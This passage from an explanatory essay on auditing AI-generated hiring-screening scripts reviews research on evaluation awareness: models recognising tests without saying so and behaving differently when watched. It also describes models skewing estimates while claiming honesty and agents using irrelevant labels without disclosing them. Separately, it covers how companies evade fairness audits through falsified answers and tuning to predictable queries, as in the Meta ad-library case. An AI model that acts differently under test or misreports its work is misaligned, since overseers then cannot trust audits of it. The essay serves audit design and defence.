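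The remedy is also the same, and it can begin before anyone has determined intent. Someone has to correct the branch and reconsider the people it rejected, which here means reading 500 scans. The auditor still has a reason to investigate intent afterwards, because a person who planted one penalty may have planted others, or may put it back after the audit.

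## Whether an agent that notices a test writes different code

An auditor can ask an agent for a sample screening script to learn how it writes them. If the agent recognises the request as a test, it might write a better script than it would for an employer. The auditor couldn't tell this from the script alone, because the cue was in the request, as it was in CrowdStrike's experiment with prompts that mentioned Tibet.

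A script or a company can also detect an audit later, regardless of what the agent noticed while writing the code. A script can check for a test while it runs, like the one that drops its nationality penalty in the test folder, and anyone who reads the code can find that check. A company that answers an auditor's queries can recognise them and alter its answers.

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The concern about screening scripts rests on four premises:

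1. Agents can tell tests from real work.
2. Noticing a test changes their behaviour.
3. The change reaches the code they write.
4. The resulting script is fairer in the audit than the one they produce in use.

Some simple algebra shows how the premises combine. Suppose an agent treats a share *h* of audits as tests, and mistakenly treats a share *f* of real jobs as tests too. It writes a biased script with probability *b*(test) when it treats the request as a test, and *b*(real) when it does not. Then

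share of biased scripts in audits = *h* × *b*(test) + (1 − *h*) × *b*(real)

share of biased scripts in use = *f* × *b*(test) + (1 − *f*) × *b*(real)

and subtracting the first from the second gives

gap = (*h* − *f*) × (*b*(real) − *b*(test)).

If the agent treats 80% of audits and 20% of real jobs as tests, and writes biased scripts 10% of the time in supposed tests and 40% of the time otherwise, then 16% of its audit scripts and 34% of its real ones are biased. The gap of 18 percentage points is the product of *h* − *f*, which is 0.6, and *b*(real) − *b*(test), which is 0.3. The first premise is that *h* − *f* is above zero, and the other three together imply that *b*(real) − *b*(test) is too. If either factor is zero, there is no gap. For example, an agent that never wrote biased scripts in supposed tests would still have no gap if it took every audit and every real job for a test.

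### Telling tests from real work

The best recent measurements of the first premise come from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). It contains 746 transcripts of language models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about where it came from, such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured a model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

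They summarise each model's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model did best within each commercial family. The invented agent above, with its rates of 80% and 20%, would have an AUROC of 0.80.

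An AUROC of 0.80 is less impressive if audits are rare. If one request in 100 is an audit, about 96% of the requests that the hypothetical agent treats as audits are real jobs.

The benchmark builds on 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the highest AUROC among the nine frontier models in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The agent figure is more relevant to screening scripts, because an agent that writes a script also opens files and runs commands.

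However, the scores depend partly on which model produced the transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six. The model that produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, even though every transcript came from real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. The main cause was the models' writing style rather than the tasks. Regenerating the last few messages with another model did not remove the effect.

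A benchmark that mixes transcripts from several models can rank models wrongly. To find out whether an agent recognises a particular audit, researchers should compare the audit with the same agent's real screening jobs.

These models were also answering a direct question, whereas an agent writing a script is not asked one. Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unasked.

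Auditors' requests may give a model little sign that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that some tests involve high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so the task itself is a clue. Shortlisting accountants, by contrast, is ordinary office work, so the task alone gives no such clue.

Matched résumés are a stronger clue that a request is a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. The models nearly always recognised undisguised audits. They also declared a tie whenever they compared two otherwise identical applications, whether the difference was race or a hobby. A tie on race in such a comparison is weak evidence of fairness, because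 the models may just have noticed that the applications were otherwise the same.

Those models judged the applications directly, whereas an agent that writes a script may never see a matched pair. The auditor can run the finished script on the pairs without showing them to the agent. Even if the folder contains all 400 test résumés, an agent that opens five at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing both members of a pair. The chance is much higher if paired files are next to each other and the agent opens them in order.

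### Awareness or a response to format

A model might score well on these benchmarks because tests tend to look alike. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat transcripts from the Needham benchmark, 24 models beat chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

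They then used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately. Some looked like benchmark questions but represented real use, and others looked like casual messages but represented tests. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts, fell to 0.508, roughly chance. It correctly labelled over 90% of the tests in benchmark format, but it also labelled nearly all the real requests in that format as tests.

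For most of these small models, much of the apparent awareness was therefore a response to format. This is still a problem for the audit, because an agent that writes different code for anything resembling a benchmark gives the auditor an unrepresentative script. But the problem is easier to fix, because an auditor could remove a cue based on format by copying the wording and layout of an employer's real requests.

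The models may internally represent more than format. Nayan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity, and it could still distinguish tests from real use after rewording had made the model's own answers unreliable. The frontier models in EvalDetectBench might also rely less on format than these small models do, but that benchmark did not vary format and purpose separately.

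### Why the agent's log may not mention the test

Figures from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that an auditor can't reliably tell whether an agent noticed a test by reading its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

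Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. A classifier using each model's internal activity could separate tests from real conversations, with a best AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The internal signal also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an answer mentioned a test.

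Reading a model's internal activity does not yet reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, so that they knew which prompts it had recognised. They tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

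The sign worked poorly on the tasks most like script-writing. It appeared on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 1.1% of tasks from AgentHarm, which tests agents that use tools. The model may have rarely recognised the agent tasks as tests, but the sign probably missed some cases where it did, since it appeared on only 6.3% of these tasks even when the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation.

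### The effect of announcing a test

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest experiment on the second premise. It tests whether a model's own preferences affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In the Donation Bet task, a user asks for an estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a threshold will send money to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. In half the prompts, the good and bad causes are swapped.

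The threshold is the model's median estimate when nobody mentions a bet. A model that ignores the bet should therefore land on the side of the good cause about half the time. "Bias" here means the departure from that half, and has nothing to do with race or sex:

bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5).

A bias of 0 means the bet has no overall effect, and a bias of 1 means every estimate favours the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16. Claude models often revised an estimate step by step until it crossed the threshold, while repeatedly writing that the number was honest.

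The researchers then repeated the task with some of the models, telling them in the first sentence that the prompt was part of a model evaluation. Bias fell in almost every model. It dropped nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting. In Gemini 3.1 Pro it became negative, meaning the estimates leaned slightly towards the bad cause.

Betley and colleagues conclude from this result that hidden awareness of a test is unlikely to have driven the bias in their original findings. The objection was that the bet is an odd thing to mention, so the models may have recognised a test without saying so, and this may have produced the bias. If so, telling them about the test should have changed nothing, but it greatly reduced the bias.

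The argument is strongest against the idea that the models were already sure they were in a test. It is weaker against occasional suspicion, because a model that suspected a test only some of the time could still react to an explicit announcement. Even then, the direction of the effect supports the paper's conclusion, because if recognising a test reduces bias, occasional suspicion would have made the original figures too low.

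This is good evidence that announcing a test can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about tests that a model has to detect for itself. The announcement may also have worked simply by making the models more careful. Other additions to the prompt also reduced the bias. Anthropic's public system prompt for its chat service, which does not announce a test, more than halved the bias in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

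### Mixed results on other behaviour

A comparison by Nayan and colleagues shows why an experiment that tells models they are being tested needs a control. They gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions and measured how often the models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% with no introduction, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Compliance fell with both introductions, so the mention of a grader may not be what made the models more cautious.

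In the same study, the models best at recognising tests were the least affected by such introductions. The correlation was −0.79 and held after controlling for model size. A high score for recognising tests therefore doesn't imply that a model's behaviour will change much.

Several other studies found small or inconsistent effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance by more than 1% between conditions, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. Researchers can also manipulate a model's internal activity to make awareness more or less likely. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), this lowered the share of one model's responses that showed awareness from 17.7% to 0.81%, or raised it to 57.9%. Donnelly and colleagues note that the resulting changes in behaviour varied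 in size and direction across models.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they notice a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Noticing a test changes some behaviour in some models, but nobody can assume that it does for an untested combination of model and behaviour.

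### From behaviour to code

No published study appears to compare screening scripts written with and without signs of a test. The third premise therefore rests on related work about what can change an agent's output.

Betley and colleagues also ran the closest experiment on an agent handling a file of records. They asked coding agents to grade written answers in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but labels in the file attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as the work of more capable models, and most did not disclose using the labels. When the researchers asked for fair ratings, the bias disappeared in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not in OpenAI's Codex.

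An irrelevant detail in a file can therefore affect an agent's decisions, and a sentence in the request can sometimes prevent this. But these agents were grading answers, and the request for fairness did not mention a test.

Studies of generated code differ on how much irrelevant wording in the prompt matters. In CrowdStrike's study, political cues in the prompt affected the code's security. *SecDrift* (2026) changed the industry mentioned in the prompt and found that this had no consistent effect, though the choice of model did. Its industry prompts also left out the example that the basic prompts included, so the industry was not the only difference. Neither study mentioned a test to the model.

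Code can also do better in a test than in use when the agent has not recognised the test. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The agents they built often worked on the examples the coding agent could see but failed to meet the full requirement. An agent that repairs a screening script until the auditor's pairs match may produce the same pattern. A gap between test and use is therefore not enough to show evaluation awareness.

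### Whether the audit script would be fairer

If recognising a test does change the code, it could make the code more biased. Rabbi and colleagues found that general instructions to be fair made three of their four models write more biased functions. An agent that expects a fairness test might add a rule intended to help a disadvantaged group, like the extra point in the computer teachers example. A paired test would then find more bias in the audit script than in the real one.

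The agent might also improve only what it expects the auditor to check. For example, it might remove any use of names, sex and nationality but still record zero years of experience for unreadable scans. The audit script would then be fairer than the employer's in how it treats names, sex and nationality, but no fairer in how it treats unreadable scans. So whether the fourth premise holds can depend on whether researchers measure swapped pairs or the gap between groups.

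This problem also requires two scripts, one written for the audit and one used on real applicants. If an employer's agent wrote the script for a real vacancy and the auditor examines that same file, there was no audit for the agent to notice when it wrote the code. Even if the employer told the agent to expect an audit, any effect of that instruction is already in the file used to screen applicants. This is another reason to audit the employer's own script rather than a sample.

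### An experiment on screening scripts

Researchers could test the last two premises by giving an agent the same screening request many times, with and without signs of a test. The folder of applications should be identical each time, because tidy test résumés would lead the agent to write a script with fewer branches even if it didn't notice the test.

Three versions of the request would be enough to start with:

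- a plain request to shortlist accountants
- the same request with a sentence saying that it is part of an evaluation
- the same request with a sentence saying that it is for a real vacancy.

The third version controls for the caution that Nayan and colleagues observed when a prompt called the situation real. No version should mention fairness or a protected attribute. Chen, Tang and Storer found that naming an attribute was enough to make GPT-4o leave it out of the code, so the experiment would otherwise measure the effect of the hint.

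Each script should come from a new session with the same model, tools and settings. The agents should not receive any test cases to pass, which rules out the fitting to visible examples that Wang, Qian and colleagues observed. The researchers would then run every script on the same 10,000 real applications, in an isolated copy of the system so that no result reached an employer. For each script, they would record how often a swap changes the score, how selection rates compare across groups, and how many people each branch rejects. Anyone who reads the code to classify its branches should not know which request produced it.

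The sample size is the number of scripts, not the number of applications. Running ten thousand applications through one script can measure that script's behavior very precisely, but it doesn't show how the agent's next script would differ. With 150 scripts per version, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of biased scripts from 40% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take nearly 1,500 scripts per version.

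If the evaluation sentence reduced bias and the real-vacancy sentence did not, that would support both premises for an announced test. If both sentences reduced it equally, the cause would more likely be extra care, and employers could get the same benefit by adding a sentence to their requests. If neither had an effect, auditors would have less reason to worry about that model, although the result might not hold for its successor.

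A second experiment could use a subtler cue. The researchers would add 20 matched pairs of made-up résumés to one copy of the folder and 40 unmatched ones to another, so that both copies had the same number of synthetic files in the same formats but only the first looked like a paired audit. After the agent finished each script, they could ask whether it had taken the job for a test. Asking at that point could not affect the code, but Donnelly and colleagues caution that an answer given afterwards does not show what the model recognised at the time.

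### When the agent writes a new script for each job

An agent can write a different script for each vacancy even if it never recognises a test. Language models choose their words partly at random, and *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that the same programming requirement can produce different code when its emotional tone or communication style changes. Each vacancy also has a new folder of files, and if the first few happen to have a nationality field, the agent may write a rule for it that was absent from last month's script.

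Auditing one script tells an auditor little about the next. Chen, Tang and Storer found that 21% of GPT-4o's credit functions were biased on sex, although the biased and unbiased functions came from the same prompt. An auditor who picked one of these functions at random would have a 79% chance of getting an unbiased one. But if an agent wrote one script for each of 10 vacancies, with the same rate of bias, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one was biased.

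Auditing more scripts improves the estimate of how often the agent writes biased code, but slowly. If 30 scripts are all free of bias, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 clean scripts to lower that limit to 1%. These figures assume that the audited scripts were written under the same conditions as the employer's. If the agent writes less biased code when it recognises an audit, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the rate under audit, which is lower than the rate in the employer's scripts.

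An employer can avoid the problem by using one script for many vacancies and changing only a short list of job requirements. The audit then stays relevant as long as the code doesn't change and the auditor can confirm that the audited file is the deployed one. Otherwise, each new script needs its own audit before it rejects anyone. Running a few hundred pairs through a script takes little time, and much of the work can be automated. If every real script gets the same checks before use, the agent also has less basis for treating an audited job differently from any other.

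## What a predictable audit misses and how hidden queries help

A few hundred pairs will expose a common fault in a script but will probably miss a rare one. Suppose a guard holds for a share *p* of the records that the auditor's generator produces. Each independent record misses the branch with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of *n* records reaches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of test records that meet the guard | Chance that 200 records reach the branch | Records needed for a 95% chance |
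|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 86.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 18.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 29,956 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

In the accountant example, 3% of the real applications have a nationality field. If the test résumés had included the field as often, an audit of 200 pairs would almost certainly have run branch B at least once. The auditor's generator never produced the field, so the audit could not run that branch.

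In the formula, *n* is the number of pairs, because the two résumés in a pair share the same format and dates. The auditor's 400 résumés therefore gave 200 chances to reach a branch. A set of 1,000 résumés with ten versions for each of 100 candidates would give only 100 chances. Even these may not be independent if one language model wrote all the candidates from one prompt, since it may keep producing similar careers.

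A guard that holds for 0.1% of records affects ten people in a folder of 10,000, but 10,000 people if a vendor's script handles ten million applications. Guards that require two conditions are often this rare. If 3% of files have a nationality field, 4% show an old graduation date and the two are unrelated, only 0.12% have both. An audit of 200 pairs with the same mix would have about a 21% chance of reaching that branch.

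The auditor can address this by making a rare feature more common in the test set. If one pair in ten has a nationality field, about 20 of the 200 pairs will reach branch B. The auditor then has to weight the results to estimate the effect on real applicants, because a penalty that appears in 10% of these pairs would affect only 3% of production files. This works for any feature the auditor thinks of. To find the others, the auditor can choose test values from the script's code or build tests from real records.

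### Reaching a branch without exposing it

A test can run branch B without revealing the penalty, which shows up only if the swap also changes what the branch reads. The formula should therefore use *V*(audit), the share of test pairs for which the swap changes the result.

Suppose 3% of the 200 test pairs have a nationality field. Swapping names cannot expose branch B, and the chance that swapping nationalities will expose it depends on how many nationalities the script accepts. Suppose the two nationalities in each swap are picked at random from 50. If the script accepts 25 of them, about half the swaps pair an accepted nationality with one that isn't, and the audit exposes the penalty 95% of the time. If the script accepts 45, most swaps are between two accepted nationalities, and the chance falls to 67%.

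The chance falls further if the auditor sees only who makes the shortlist. Suppose the script accepts 25 of the 50 nationalities, and losing 10 points changes the outcome for one applicant in ten. The audit would then expose the penalty about 26% of the time, rather than the 95% it would if the auditor compared scores. An auditor should ask for the scores, even if the employer normally uses only the final list.

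### The Meta Ad Library

These calculations assume that nobody prepares for the auditor's questions. A Reuters investigation of internal documents, republished by Malay Mail as *‘Not findable’* (2026), describes how Meta prepared for a test it could predict.

Japanese regulators were concerned about scam ads, some of which used AI-generated celebrity endorsements. They searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, as a simple test of how well the company was tackling the problem. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

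Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. By the end, they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe and India.

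Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions did benefit users, but the regulators were using the searches to judge the whole problem. If there were 10,000 scam ads and the predictable searches returned 300 of them, deleting those 300 would empty the search results but leave 9,700 ads in place. According to the documents, Meta's teams wanted to make problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

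The European Commission has since taken the preliminary view that Meta did too little about scam ads in the EU. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission's findings concern Meta's risk assessments, its detection of fake accounts and its tools for reporting ads. Meta rejects the findings. The article does not mention the search clean-up.

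A screening vendor could do something similar if it knew that an auditor always used the same names or nationalities. It could correct how the script treats those and leave the rest alone, much like the narrow repair that adds Turkish to the list of accepted nationalities. All the vendor's answers in the audit would be true, so checking them for falsification would reveal nothing. The auditor would need test cases that the vendor could not predict.

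### How few answers a company has to change

A company could also give the auditor false answers if the auditor does not have the script and has to send test records to an interface that the company runs. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers such a company would have to change.

Their auditor compares the selection rates of two groups and passes the company if the gap is within a tolerance, ε. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the number of test records from that group, so a change in the smaller group has the larger effect. To pass, the company has to change at least

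(gap − ε) × (number of test records in the smaller group)

answers, rounded up. In their example, the auditor sends 400 records, half from each group, and the gap is one percentage point above the tolerance. The company needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

A gap further above the tolerance is not much harder to hide. If it is five points above, changing 10 answers is enough, or two if the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 records. Equal numbers from each group make the audit harder to cheat, which is a reason to use them even when most real applicants come from one group.

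Paired tests have the same weakness. If branch B made six of 200 pairs differ, the company could make every pair match by changing six answers. It could also recognise the pairs easily, since few real applicants send résumés identical to someone else's except for the name or nationality.

### Canary queries

An auditor can catch false answers by including *canary queries*, which are test records whose answers the auditor already knows. If the company returns a different answer, the auditor has evidence that it altered the result.

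Suppose the company changes *m* of its *n* answers and the auditor has planted *k* canaries. A company that recognises a canary will leave its answer alone, so Godinot and colleagues also include *q*, the probability that it fails to recognise one. The chance of catching the company is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With 400 queries and 20 canaries that the company cannot recognise (*q* = 1), the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching two changed answers and an 88% chance of catching 40. Canaries are therefore much better at exposing large-scale falsification than the two changes in the example. To have a 95% chance of catching those two changes, the auditor would already need to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries.

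Canaries for a screening script are also hard to obtain. Godinot and colleagues suggest asking people to label the records or querying the company's public service. Human labels suit tasks with an agreed answer, but in hiring, a mismatch between a human label and the script's output could just be a difference of opinion.

Real decisions make better canaries because an applicant who kept her application and the employer's response can show what the script did with that file. The auditor can include the file in the audit and see whether the company gives the same answer. The auditor has to confirm that the script has not changed since she applied, because an honest update could produce a different result. The company may recognise a file it has already processed, which would lower *q*.

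### Public test data

An auditor without canaries might compare the company's answers with a labelled data set, assuming that a reasonable system should mostly agree with the labels. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, show why that data set should not be public.

They describe the auditor's expectations as a set of plausible systems, such as all those whose error on the labelled data is below a threshold. The auditor considers the company honest if its answers fit one of these systems, and fair if the gap between groups is zero. They assume that at least one system is both plausible and fair, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the company without asking it anything. But a company that knows the auditor's data can find such a system and pass both checks every time by returning its answers during the audit, while using a different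 system on the public.

Their remedy is a private labelled data set. The company can still try to look fair while changing as few answers as possible, but it no longer knows which changes will look suspicious. Finding the best changes is the same mathematical problem as repairing an unfair model, except that the company solves it only for the audit records. The researchers therefore used four existing repair methods to simulate dishonest companies.

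In tests on employment data from the US census and on photographs of celebrities, these companies could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then increased the audit from 100 records to 5,000. When the task was to decide whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap a company could hide fell to zero. In the other three settings, which included predicting whether someone had a job, the company could still hide some unfairness.

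The researchers attribute the difference to how predictable the task is. Well-trained models largely agree on who is smiling, so the auditor can set a strict threshold and altered answers stand out. They agree less about who is employed, and honest systems make enough errors that dishonest ones are hard to tell apart from them. Choosing accountants is probably closer to the employment task. The method also cannot catch the company if the private labels contain no gap between the groups, because answers altered to look fair won't conflict with them.

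Another approach is to compare the company's answers to the auditor with those it gives the public. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, call the deception *fairwashing* and prove that an auditor who sees only the company's interface cannot detect a form of it that meets the fairness threshold. In their simulation, the company changed 32% of its rejections of women to acceptances to meet the four-fifths rule. With a budget of 750 queries, an auditor who checked 127 answers against the public service detected the deception 70% of the time.

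The records from the two sources did not match perfectly because the public service did not list gender, so the auditor inferred it from first names with 94.2% accuracy. An auditor can allow for such errors, but must measure the error rate independently. A company that supplied the rate could inflate it enough to pass off its false answers as expected errors. Researchers have also shown that companies can manipulate tools that explain a model's decisions, so an explanation that looks fair is not independent evidence either.

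### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that prevents the company from knowing which of its answers the auditor will use. It has four steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large *candidate set* of records. Either of them can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The company runs its system on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It also sends the auditor a cryptographic summary of the table, which commits it to those answers.
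3. The auditor picks a random sample of the candidates and retrieves only their answers, without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from that sample.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, which lets someone fetch an entry from a database without the owner learning which entry it was. In effect, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a one at the wanted position and zeros everywhere else. The company combines this list with its table without being able to decrypt it. The auditor then decrypts the result to get the chosen answer, and uses the commitment from the second step to verify that the company has not altered the table since.

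A company might accept this protocol more readily than a larger ordinary audit, because the auditor still sees only the sample and not the rest of the table, which might reveal more about how the system works.

A dishonest company now has to change answers throughout the candidate set to be confident of passing. Suppose the set has 2,000 records, half from each group, and the gap is 11 percentage points when the tolerance is 10. The company must change 10 answers to bring the gap down to the tolerance, compared with two in the ordinary audit of 400 records. But 10 in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so each canary is no more likely to expose the company.

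The benefit comes from the random sample. If the gap in the candidate set is exactly 10 points, the gap in a sample of 400 will be above 10 about half the time, and the company will fail. With selection rates around 20%, the company would have to reduce the gap to about six points below the tolerance to have a 95% chance of passing. That would take about 69 changes, or 3.5% of its answers. Twenty canaries would then catch the company about half the time, compared with one time in ten in the ordinary audit.

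Godinot and colleagues give a more general formula. If the company accepts a probability δ of failing, it is enough to change

(gap − ε + γ) × (number of candidates in the smaller group)

answers, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ *s*) and *s* is the size of the smaller group in the sample. The margin γ is cautious. With 200 records from each group and a 5% chance of failing, it is about 21 points, compared with six in the calculation above. The formula gives a number of changes that is sufficient, so a company might get away with fewer.

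### Experiments and costs

The researchers applied these formulas to seven combinations of data set and protected attribute, using data on credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. In each case, the company wanted to hide half of its gap. The sample was half the size of the candidate set, and the company failed to recognise a canary 80% of the time. The table shows four of the combinations.

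| Data and attribute | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, hidden queries | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Detection with 50 canaries, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Reoffending, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit-card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

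Hiding the queries roughly doubled the chance of detection when that chance was low. The hate-speech result was still very poor because the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the records. A company could hide half of such a gap with very few changes.

The share of changed answers doubles because the researchers assumed that the company would remove its whole gap instead of half. By their formula, the safety margin exceeded the tolerance in all seven combinations, so no number of changes could guarantee the intended 80% chance of passing. A company willing to take a greater risk of failing would change fewer answers and be harder to catch. The detection rates come from the formula for canaries, not from trials in which someone tried to deceive an auditor.

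Retrieval is fast. Fetching one answer from a 128-kibibyte table, which has ample room for 10,000 scores, took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data. At that rate, an auditor could fetch 400 answers in under half a second. Even with an 8-gibibyte table, each answer took less than four seconds. These times exclude the preparation beforehand. The company also has to run its system on every candidate, but that should add little time for a screening script.

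The company still knows every record in the candidate set, so it can alter its answers throughout the set and hope that the canaries don't reveal the changes. An auditor could avoid a shared set by having the company run its model on encrypted records, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for most audits. With a screening script, the auditor can often get a copy and run it independently, which is simpler and gives the company no chance to alter the answers.

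### Changing the system after the audit

Even a company that answers every question honestly could switch to a different system after the audit. *Manipulation-proof auditing* tries to choose questions that would limit such a switch. It assumes that the auditor can repeat the questions later, so the new system has to give the same answers. The audit is manipulation-proof if every system that gives those answers has nearly the same gap between groups.

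Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) show in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the company can use a model flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than picking them at random, because the answer to one question reveals nothing about how the new system must answer another.

An ordinary program has that flexibility because a programmer can add a condition for any record. Suppose an auditor checks 200 applicants from each of two groups of 5,000 and finds equal selection rates. A new script could give those 400 applicants the same results as before while accepting everyone else in one group and rejecting everyone else in the other. The groups' selection rates would then differ by 96 percentage points, but auditing the same 400 applicants again would not reveal it.

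No employer would use such an absurd script, but the example shows that an auditor cannot tell from the answers alone how a later script will behave. The auditor has to find out which version is in use, or test the new one with different records.

### Varying one cue at a time

A script can also produce misleading answers without any action by the company during the audit, if it contains a branch that recognises the test. Ferrara proposes a way to look for such triggers in AI systems. The tester keeps the task the same and changes one kind of cue at a time, then measures how much the system's behaviour changes. He names five kinds of cue:

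- the wording or format of the input
- information outside the content, such as the account that submitted it
- the apparent identity of the person asking
- the overall pattern of the inputs
- signs that someone is monitoring the system.

This gives five measurements. If four are close to the system's normal variation and one is much larger, the larger one indicates what kind of cue triggers the change. A tester can do this through a public interface, without access to the system's internals.

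For a screening script, the auditor could submit the same résumés from an ordinary account and from the auditor's account, or mix the matched pairs into a batch of ordinary applications. If the script always gives the same file the same score, the auditor doesn't need to allow for normal variation. If it penalizes applicants for their nationality only when the pairs come from the ordinary account, the auditor has found a serious problem.

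Changing one cue at a time can miss a trigger that responds to either of two cues. Suppose a script cancels its penalty if it finds the auditor's account or a test folder, and the audit uses both. Changing only one leaves the other in place, so the penalty stays hidden. The auditor would find this trigger by starting from ordinary conditions and adding one cue at a time. That approach would miss a trigger that needs both cues, but starting from the audit conditions and removing one cue at a time would reveal it. If each of the five cues has two settings, running 200 pairs under each of the 32 combinations takes 6,400 pairs, which is practical for a script but might be expensive for a large language model.

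Ferrara presents the protocol as a research proposal and reports no validation of it. Nobody has measured how often it would find a planted trigger or raise a false alarm. He also acknowledges that it would miss a trigger that responds to a sixth kind of cue, such as the probing itself.

### Which remedy fits which threat

The right defence depends on why the audit would miss the bias.

| Threat | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
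|---|---|---|
| The trigger is rare in the test records | More records, or a larger share with the trigger | The swap may not change what the branch reads |
| The trigger never appears in the test records | New kinds of record | The auditor may overlook a trigger |
| The company corrects only the cases it expects in the audit | Private test records, new for each audit | The company may predict them from earlier audits |
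| The company gives the auditor false answers | Hidden queries with canaries, or an independent run of the script | Canaries may miss a small number of changes |
| The script recognises the test conditions | Changing the cues around the same records | The script may respond to a cue that nobody varied |
| The company changes the script afterwards | Checking the version in use | The company may change it again |

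Hidden queries make it harder for a company to alter its answers, but they can't make a branch run if no record in the candidate set meets its guard. Suppose the candidate set contains 10,000 plain-text résumés with recent graduation dates and no nationality field. The company runs the accountant script on all of them and reports every answer honestly. The auditor retrieves 400 answers in secret, and every canary matches. Branches A, B and C have still not run, because none of the 10,000 records meets their guards.

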